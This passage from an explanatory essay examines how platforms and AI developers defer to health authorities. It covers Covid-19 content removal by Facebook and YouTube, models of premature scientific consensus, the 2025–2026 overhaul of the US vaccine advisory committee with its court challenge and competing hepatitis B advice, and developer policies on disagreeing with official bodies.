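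Facebook lifted the ban on 26 May, citing the investigations and advice from public health experts. Morris (2021) notes in *Facebook will no longer remove claims that COVID-19 is man-made* that questions about the origin had become more prominent that week. No decisive evidence had appeared since February, but more scientists and officials were now saying openly that the origin was unsettled, as it had been when Facebook called the claim debunked.

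The origin of Covid-19 is still disputed. In June 2025, WHO's expert group concluded that the available evidence favoured natural spread from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. Many of the earliest known cases clustered around a market in Wuhan that sold live animals. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and the group could not rule out a laboratory accident, partly because China had not supplied data the group had asked for. The FBI, the US Department of Energy and the CIA lean towards a laboratory-related origin, the last two with low confidence. Other US agencies have leaned towards a natural origin, also with low confidence.

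These disagreements are mostly about whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, and a natural virus that scientists had collected could have escaped from one. In 2023, almost all the US agencies judged that the virus had not been genetically engineered. Facebook's reversal therefore does not show that the claim it had banned, that the virus was man-made, was correct. A fair label for that claim in February 2021 would have been "unlikely, but not ruled out". By listing it with the myth that vaccines cause autism, Facebook gave it the same label as a claim that researchers had tested thoroughly.

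### How removal hides mistakes

Someone who ignores official advice can still explain why, and others can check the explanation. If a platform removes the explanation, its users lose a way of judging the advice. When a site deletes videos by doctors who disagree with WHO, its users will see doctors agreeing with WHO whether or not WHO is right. Like the agreement between Goldman's guru and followers, this agreement is very little evidence that the advice is correct.

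The philosopher Kevin Zollman used computer models to study how a scientific community can agree too soon. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), each simulated researcher repeatedly chooses whichever of two options looks better at the time, observes the results and shares them with some colleagues.

Suppose five doctors know that an old treatment cures half of all patients. A new one actually cures 60%, but the doctors have no idea whether it is better or worse than the old one. Each doctor tries it on three patients.

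| Doctor | Cured by the new treatment | Next choice, using only own results | Next choice, using everyone's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 3 | Old | Old |
| B | 1 of 3 | Old | Old |
| C | 1 of 3 | Old | Old |
| D | 2 of 3 | New | Old |
| E | 3 of 3 | New | Old |
| All five | 7 of 15 (47%) | | |

If the doctors share their results, they all go back to the old treatment. Nobody collects more evidence about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. If they do not share at first, D and E keep using the new treatment. Suppose each of them treats another 30 patients and cures 60%. The combined record is then 43 cures out of 75, or 57%, which is enough to persuade the others.

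This kind of bad luck is fairly common. The pooled results of 15 patients would make the better treatment look worse about 21% of the time, while the chance that all five doctors would separately get a discouraging result is only about 0.5%. Sharing does have an immediate benefit. A doctor who sees the pooled results chooses the better treatment next 79% of the time, compared with 65% for a doctor who relies on three patients.

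Zollman's simulations showed the same trade-off. Groups in which everyone saw everyone's results agreed faster, but they settled on the worse option more often than groups with fewer connections. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) applied this finding to ulcer research. A 1954 study of more than 1,000 stomach biopsies found no bacteria living there, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria caused ulcers. Warren and Marshall revived it almost 30 years later. Zollman found that stubborn researchers could also keep a group from agreeing too early, although a group that was both stubborn and poorly connected might take far too long to agree.

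Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that the effect appears mainly when the problem is hard, with few researchers, small samples and options that are nearly equal. When evidence is plentiful, more communication does little harm. Evidence on how Covid-19 spread was scarce and poor in early 2020, so the warning is relevant to that period, but it would be a weak argument for continuing to debate whether 5G causes the disease.

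A removal rule is also worse than full sharing in one respect. When the five doctors pool their results, everyone can see that D and E did well. A platform that enforced the majority's conclusion would remove D's and E's reports, so the other three would not hear about the next 60 patients.

YouTube's rule probably had more effect on what the public heard than on what scientists could learn from one another. The aerosol researchers published their letter in a medical journal, newspapers covered it, and Japan had accepted airborne spread early and acted on it. But public attention can still influence experts, and WHO's July brief came out soon after the press coverage of the letter.

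In Quebec, nurses could challenge the official position enforced on them. In June 2020, the province's director of public health barred health workers from wearing N95 masks, which filter out small particles, except during a few procedures. The nurses' union went to a labour tribunal, where an expert for the other side testified that there was no evidence of significant airborne spread. In March 2021, the tribunal ruled for the nurses and called that expert's arguments fallacious. A group of 109 health professionals then disputed the ruling in a public letter. The order had restricted nurses for nine months, but the province's experts had to defend their evidence before the tribunal.

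A language model trained to match WHO guidance in April 2020 would have given every user the same wrong answer about whether the virus spread through the air. It would not have removed anyone's posts, but people who relied on it instead of searching for themselves would have been less likely to come across the aerosol scientists.

### The case for removing false claims

False medical claims did serious harm during the pandemic. In Iran, people drank methanol, a poisonous alcohol, after hearing that alcohol could kill the virus. Md Saiful Islam and colleagues, who collected reports of Covid-19 rumours from around the world in 2020, put the toll at about 800 deaths and 5,876 hospital admissions. Wojcicki later defended YouTube's rules by citing attacks on 5G equipment by people who blamed it for Covid-19 (Fortune, 2022).

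Claims about vaccines could affect many more people. In September 2020, before Britain or the United States had approved a Covid-19 vaccine, Sahil Loomba and colleagues showed people in both countries misinformation about the vaccines. The share who said they would definitely accept one fell by about six percentage points more than in a group that saw accurate information. The study measured intentions right after people saw the posts, so the effect on actual vaccination may have been smaller. Even a fraction of that drop would mean many avoidable deaths in a large country.

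YouTube also needed a standard that thousands of moderators could apply within minutes. The moderators could not assess virology papers, and even specialists were struggling. Hamilton Hurwitz, Dunn and colleagues (2025), in *From evidence to policy*, recall that WHO's own guideline developers began with indirect evidence from other diseases, and that randomised trials were scarce or missing. YouTube itself had less expertise than WHO and no better claim to decide. Most claims that contradicted WHO were surely wrong, so following WHO would have given the right verdict far more often than not.

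That average hides large differences between claims. Someone who believes that methanol cures Covid-19 may drink it and die within days, and no serious scientist defended the idea. If the virus had not been airborne, people who believed it was would mostly have opened windows and worn masks, although a rush for high-grade masks could have left hospitals short. The claim that the virus was man-made contained no dangerous advice, though it may have encouraged hostility towards Chinese people. Under its original rule of removing only what could cause imminent injury, Facebook would have removed the methanol claim and left the other two open to argument.

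Removal also missed much of the harmful material. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated in *Science* in 2024 that unflagged posts raising doubts about vaccines did about 46 times as much to discourage vaccination among American Facebook users as posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false, mainly because many more people saw the unflagged posts. Some of these were accurate news stories, such as one about a doctor who died two weeks after being vaccinated. A rule against contradicting health authorities would not have covered that story, since it reported a real death that officials were investigating.

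Labels are a milder alternative to removal. Rosen reports that Facebook put warnings on about 40 million posts in March 2020, and that 95% of the time, people who saw a warning did not go on to view the post. Facebook did not say how many would have viewed it without the warning, so the size of the effect is unknown. But a labelled post stays up, so a curious doctor can still find it, and the platform can remove the label if the dissenter turns out to be right.

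In the 2021 post that announced the million removals, YouTube argued that technology companies should not set the boundaries of misinformation "in the absence of certainty". But it treated Covid-19 as a case where expert consensus supplied the necessary facts. By then WHO had changed its position on airborne spread, so the consensus was a less certain guide than YouTube assumed.

### Withdrawal and the letter of 2025

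YouTube ended several of its Covid-19 rules in 2023 and the remaining standalone ones in 2024. On 23 September 2025, lawyers for its parent company, Alphabet, wrote to the House Judiciary Committee that creators could return if YouTube had closed their channels for repeatedly breaking Covid-19 or election rules that were no longer in effect. CBS News' *YouTube to start bringing back accounts of creators banned for misinformation* names Dan Bongino, then deputy director of the FBI, among the banned creators. The letter called the reliance on health authorities "well-intentioned" but said it "should never come at the expense of public debate", as quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation.

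Alphabet also complained that Biden administration officials had pressed it to remove videos that did not break its rules, though Lawfare notes that the company said it had resisted. Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that 20 Alphabet employees had testified and none had described coercion or undue pressure. Raskin also pointed out that the removals had begun under President Trump, and that within days of the letter YouTube agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle a lawsuit by Trump. Alphabet had reasons to please the government in 2025, so its letter is poor evidence of whether the rule had worked. A better test would be to sample the removed videos and count how many made claims that later evidence supported.

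As of July 2026, YouTube's *Medical misinformation policy* no longer mentions WHO, but it still prohibits information about prevention, treatment or transmission that contradicts "local health authorities". A video about a vaccine can therefore break the policy in one country but not in another, and a government can change which videos break it by replacing its health advisers.

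## The US vaccine committee since 2025: who appoints the panel

On 9 June 2025, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), the expert panel that recommends who should get which vaccines and when. Six months later, his appointees dropped the committee's advice to vaccinate every newborn against hepatitis B. A language model trained to follow the official panel would have changed its answer too, although no new study had shown the earlier advice to be wrong.

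### What depends on the committee's votes

ACIP has advised the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) since 1964. The committee reviews the evidence on a vaccine and votes, and the CDC's director then decides whether to adopt the recommendation (Congressional Research Service, *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026*, 2026). The votes combine facts and values. The committee's framework covers values, acceptability, cost, equity and feasibility as well as a vaccine's benefits and harms (IDSA Reporter, *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved*, 2026).

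Congress has written the committee into several laws, which Brian Murphy, a federal judge, lists in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026). Private insurers must cover the vaccines the committee recommends at no cost to the patient. Medicaid, veterans' health benefits and the Vaccines for Children programme also depend on its recommendations. Through that programme, the government buys vaccines for children from low-income families. The CDC's schedule also affects whether doctors are liable if a vaccine injures someone.

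The label on a recommendation also affects how doctors offer a vaccine. If it is "routine", they give it by default. Under "shared clinical decision-making", the doctor and the patient or parent decide case by case. Insurance still covered the vaccines that moved from the first category to the second in January 2026, but *Issues a Preliminary Injunction*, from Arizona's public health association (AzPHA), argues that a routine recommendation makes vaccination normal and keeps uptake high.

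### Why Kennedy dismissed the members

Kennedy explained the dismissals in *The Wall Street Journal* the same day, writing that conflicts of interest had plagued the committee for years and that it approved whatever vaccine came before it. His department added that the Biden administration had appointed all 17 members, so President Trump could not have chosen a majority until 2028.

The complaint about conflicts has some basis. In 2009, the health department's inspector general found at least one omission in 97% of the disclosure forms from advisers on CDC committees. Many of the omissions were clerical, but the inspector also found that the CDC had failed to identify or resolve potential conflicts for 64% of the advisers.

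Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in August 2025 that the share of ACIP members declaring a conflict of interest had fallen from 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. On a committee of 17, 5% is about one person, who could abstain from the relevant votes. Members declared their own conflicts, so the true share may have been higher. Even so, Kennedy's description fitted the committee of 2000 far better than the one he dismissed.

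The committee had also stopped recommending particular vaccines when new evidence showed problems with them. In 1999, it withdrew its recommendation of a rotavirus vaccine after reports that it could cause a bowel obstruction. In 2016, it advised against a nasal flu vaccine that had stopped working well.

### The new members

Kennedy announced his first appointments two days after the dismissals. The usual process took about two years and included a wide call for candidates, letters of recommendation, conflict-of-interest forms and a steering committee review. Murphy estimated that the new process took less than four months, even on the most generous assumptions.

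By March 2026 the committee had 15 members. Murphy examined the qualifications of 13 and thought that four had meaningful experience with vaccines. He assumed that the other two, both recent appointees, were also qualified, which brought his count to at most six. Of the remaining nine, six worked in pharmacy, obstetrics, psychiatry, paediatric cardiology, emergency medicine and transplant surgery, and he saw no evidence that any of them had expertise in vaccines. The other three had some relevant experience, but he considered it insufficient. They were a professor of operations management with two papers on vaccines, both from 2025, a scientist who had worked on early mRNA technology in the 1980s and 1990s, and an epidemiologist who studied tuberculosis.

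Murphy accepted that the members might have more relevant experience than the government had shown him, since it had relied on the short biographies on the committee's website. A panel of outsiders can also be a reasonable design. The National Institutes of Health used outsiders on its consensus panels, but those panels heard the leading specialists as witnesses and excluded anyone who had taken a public position on the question. Several of Kennedy's appointees had publicly criticised Covid-19 vaccines, and he removed representatives of medical societies from the working groups that review the evidence, calling their organisations special interest groups.

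### Seven months of changes

| Date | Change | Did ACIP vote on it? |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Kennedy tells the CDC to stop recommending Covid-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women | No |
| June 2025 | Flu vaccines should no longer contain thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative | Yes |
| September 2025 | Children under four should not get the combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox | Yes |
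| September 2025 | Covid-19 vaccination becomes an individual decision | Yes |
| December 2025 | Hepatitis B vaccination becomes an individual decision for babies whose mothers test negative | Yes, 8 to 3 |
| January 2026 | The CDC cuts the number of routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11 | No |

*So far, ACIP vaccine recommendations in line with the world* (Serebrov, 2025) found that the new committee's recommendations up to October 2025 matched global norms or were more generous. The September vote on the combined vaccine, which Lee (2025) describes in *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change*, had a medical basis, because the vaccine causes roughly one more fever-related seizure than separate injections for every 2,300 to 2,600 toddlers who receive it as their first dose. Researchers had known this for more than 15 years, though, and the previous members had dealt with it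 by preferring separate injections for the first dose while leaving parents a choice.

The largest change bypassed even the new committee. On 5 January 2026, the CDC's acting director, Jim O'Neill, revised the childhood schedule on the advice of three other health officials, none of whom then worked at the CDC. President Trump had asked for a schedule closer to those of other developed countries, and O'Neill cited discussions with officials from Japan, Germany and Denmark. After the revision, a model told to follow "the official panel" would have behaved differently from one told to follow "the official schedule".

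### The court ruling and a committee that cannot meet

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued in July 2025. On 16 March 2026, Murphy suspended the January schedule, the appointments of all 13 members he had examined, and every vote they had taken. He left the May 2025 instruction on Covid-19 vaccines in place because it was unclear whether a court could still review it.

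Murphy ruled on procedure and did not decide which schedule was medically better. Federal law requires advisory committees to be "fairly balanced" in their points of view and in relation to the work they do. He concluded that the government had probably broken this law and had abandoned its own selection rules without explanation. He suspended even the four members who seemed qualified because he thought the selection process had tainted the whole committee.

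During the hearings, Murphy tested the limits of the government's discretion by asking whether a court could intervene if the health secretary recommended an injection that gave people measles instead of one that prevented it. The government's lawyer answered that it could not. The example was deliberately absurd, but a model that treats the official position as ground truth would have no more protection against bad advice than the lawyer thought the courts could offer.

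A health department spokesman told Fierce Pharma, in *Judge pumps brakes on RFK Jr.'s vaccine overhaul*, that he expected a higher court to overturn the decision. But the government appealed only against the suspension of the appointments, not the loss of the schedule or the votes. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, reports that some of the three judges questioned Murphy's remedy at the hearing on 6 October. The chief judge, David Barron, said it was hard to know exactly what harm the order was meant to address.

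In August 2026, the President signed an executive order that recommended fewer vaccines for most children, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*. Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026) reports that the order also called for spreading childhood vaccines over separate visits.

By the October hearing, ACIP had not met since the ruling and had cancelled two meetings. The health department is taking nominations for new members until 31 December 2026. Rochelle Walensky, a former CDC director, told a medical conference that the June 2026 charter they will work under narrows the committee's role in recommending vaccines. She also listed questions that nobody was deciding in the meantime, such as whether babies should get an extra early dose of measles vaccine during the current outbreak. A developer who relies on one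 official panel needs a plan for periods when it issues no recommendations.

### One newborn, three official answers

Hepatitis B is a virus that attacks the liver. About 90% of babies who catch it at birth stay infected for life, which can lead to cirrhosis or liver cancer. A vaccine given within 24 hours of birth usually prevents infection. For years, the CDC recommended it for nearly all newborns, including those whose mothers had tested negative, because tests can be wrong, hospitals can misread or lose results, and babies can catch the virus from other people at home.

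Suppose a mother who tested negative asks a model whether her healthy baby should have the vaccine at birth. A model that follows the committee's recommendation in force would answer as follows:

| Date of the question | Answer |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Yes, within 24 hours |
| January 2026 | Decide with your doctor, and if you skip the dose at birth, wait at least two months |
| April 2026 | Yes, within 24 hours |

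The first change came after the new members voted, and the second came after a court ruled on how Kennedy had chosen them. Neither change followed a discovery about the vaccine. Shortly before the December vote, the Vaccine Integrity Project, an independent group at the University of Minnesota, reviewed more than 400 studies and found no health benefit from delaying the first dose. The peanut advice, by contrast, changed because experts re-examined the evidence and a trial then tested it.

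The vote also shows how much depends on appointments. If three of the eight members in the majority had voted the other way, the committee would have kept the old advice by six votes to five. Kennedy had replaced every member, and the RAND/UCLA panels showed that replacing one or two people can change a borderline verdict.

Defenders of the December vote could fairly say that the question involves values. Denmark vaccinates at birth only the babies of infected mothers, and its doctors have access to the same studies. Suppose that without the birth dose, one baby in 20,000 whose mother tested negative would catch the virus. A parent might consider that risk small enough to wait. Across three million such births, the same risk would mean 150 infections, about 135 of them lifelong, which a public health agency might find unacceptable. The parent and the agency could both be reasoning correctly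 from the same figures. Whether American hospitals miss more infected mothers than Danish ones do is a factual question, however, and if they do, the Danish comparison is less helpful.

A developer could avoid most of the trouble by separating two questions. "What does the CDC recommend?" has an official answer, and a model should give the current one because a family's insurance may depend on it. The answer to "Should my baby have this vaccine?" depends on the benefits, the risks and the parents' priorities. In January 2026, a good answer to the second question would have needed only one new sentence, saying that the federal recommendation had changed but the evidence had not, and that the country's main paediatric society still advised vaccinating at birth.

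### The paediatricians' schedule

The American Academy of Pediatrics published its own schedule in August 2025 and updated it in January 2026. The two schedules still agreed about most of the best-known childhood vaccines, including those against measles, polio, whooping cough and tetanus. The main differences were these:

| Vaccine | CDC, January 2026 | American Academy of Pediatrics |
|---|---|---|
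| Hepatitis B | Individual decision if the mother tests negative | All newborns |
| Rotavirus | Individual decision | All infants |
| Influenza | Individual decision | Every year from six months |
| Hepatitis A | High-risk children, or individual decision | All young children |
| Meningitis (types A, C, W and Y) | High-risk children, or individual decision | All adolescents |
| Covid-19 | Individual decision | All children aged 6–23 months, and older children at higher risk |
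| HPV | One dose | Two or three doses |

The Congressional Research Service reports in *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* that some states have adopted the medical societies' schedules in their vaccine policies. An "official" answer could therefore depend on whether the user meant the state or the federal government. YouTube's ban on contradicting "local health authorities" has the same ambiguity.

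In a post, Kennedy called the Academy's first schedule "corporate-friendly" and warned doctors that the law might not shield them from liability if their recommendations departed from the CDC's. When the government's lawyers later argued that the CDC's schedule was only advice without direct legal effect, Murphy quoted the post against them.

The societies do not claim to be a full substitute for the committee. A past president of the American College of Physicians, speaking at the same conference as Walensky, said they lacked the resources and called their advice "a Band-Aid, but a necessary one". The societies can advise doctors on what to recommend but cannot add a vaccine to the list that the federal programme buys for poor children.

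### Which body a layperson should trust

Goldman's five kinds of evidence give a parent, or a developer, a way to choose without being able to judge the virology.

The Academy has the stronger credentials, at least on the evidence before Murphy. It can draw on specialists in childhood infections, while most of the 13 appointees he examined had no clear expertise in vaccines. A rule such as "trust ACIP" seemed safe before 2025 partly because the old committee would also have done well on credentials, but the committee kept its name when its members' qualifications changed.

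Most American medical societies that took a position sided with the Academy. Their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments would be, because they read the same studies and many had relied on the same committee's reviews for years. Foreign health authorities are more independent. Nearly all recommend vaccinating children against measles, but several do not give every newborn the hepatitis B vaccine. A layperson could reasonably conclude that the evidence for measles vaccination is overwhelming and that the timing of the hepatitis B vaccine depends more on local conditions.

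Both sides have interests that could bias them. Vaccine manufacturers have donated to the Academy, and its members are paid to give vaccines. In June 2025, the press reported that two of Kennedy's first appointees had been expert witnesses in lawsuits against the manufacturer Merck. Kennedy had campaigned against vaccines for years before he chose the committee. The risk of bias in choosing the panel matters more than any one member's income, because a person who picks every member can influence every vote.

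The new committee had almost no track record. The Academy has a long but imperfect one, which includes the peanut advice it issued in 2000 and later withdrew. The universal hepatitis B policy has a better record. Reported new infections among American children and teenagers fell by about 99% between 1990 and 2019, although the birth dose was only one part of the policy.

A layperson can also compare how well each side explains itself. The Vaccine Integrity Project publishes its search methods so others can check its reviews. The government published an assessment of other countries' schedules, but Murphy found no explanation for bypassing the committee beyond the President's instruction. He also noted that the government made little effort to answer evidence that lower vaccination rates would harm public health. Its lawyers said it wanted to restore trust and so increase the use of vaccines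 such as the measles vaccine.

This evidence favours the Academy on the medical questions but does not give it political legitimacy. Americans elected the president who appointed Kennedy, while nobody outside the profession elected the Academy's leaders. However, an election does not make a health secretary more likely to be right about a virus, and Congress had limited what the secretary could do by requiring a balanced committee. A government may have the right to decide which vaccines it pays for without having special authority over what a model should say about their effects.

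### What developers tell their models about official bodies

Two leading AI developers have written policies against simply deferring to officials. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. Anthropic writes that seeking the truth may require disagreeing with experts. It also asks Claude to state clear empirical facts plainly even when some people do not welcome them, and to be more reserved where informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous.

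OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, has taken a similar approach with more emphasis on sources. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI told models to describe the significant views on a disputed topic, especially those supported by reliable sources, and to give each view attention in line with the evidence for it. It also mentioned representing scientific consensus where it exists. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency, and removed much of the detailed style guidance, leaving those choices to the model's judgement.

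Under either policy, the December vote alone should not have changed a model's view of the hepatitis B vaccine. OpenAI's emphasis on consensus is harder to apply when the bodies that usually express the consensus disagree. Anthropic's wording covers that case more directly, but it leaves more room for error, because officials are right most of the time and a model that is free to contradict them may do so in those cases too.

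Neither policy specifies how the model learns what the evidence shows. Developers still train and grade models with rubrics, which often follow official guidelines, as HealthBench Professional's do. Mutisya and colleagues propose linking each criterion to a dated guideline, which would have flagged the hepatitis B criteria as soon as the CDC changed its advice. This would have helped if someone had then asked why the guideline had changed. If the developer's software had copied the new version into the rubric automatically, Kennedy's appointments would have affected the model within days, regardless of its constitution's guidance on evidence.

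### A council that OpenAI can overrule

A panel can also be competent and independent but have no power. In October 2025, OpenAI set up an eight-member Expert Council on Well-Being and AI to advise it on what healthy use of AI looks like. On the day OpenAI announced the council, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December.

OpenAI missed that date. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that when the company discussed the plan with the council in January 2026, all the members opposed it. They worried that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would get past the age checks. OpenAI still intended to go ahead, but it postponed the launch again in March. Later that month, the *Financial Times* reported that it had shelved the feature indefinitely. The reported reasons included wanting to focus on its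 main products and unease among staff and investors. The council got the result it wanted, but it is unclear how much its advice contributed.

OpenAI would not necessarily have been wrong to overrule the council. Psychologists can estimate how many users might become dependent on a sexual chatbot, but whether adults should be free to take that risk is partly a question of values. The company should still have to answer the experts' factual warnings. ACIP votes in public, and its written procedures require documentation at each step when the CDC's director accepts or rejects a recommendation. OpenAI's council has no such procedure, so the public learned of its unanimous objection from a newspaper. The company could publish the council's advice on a planned feature, and its own reply, before launch.
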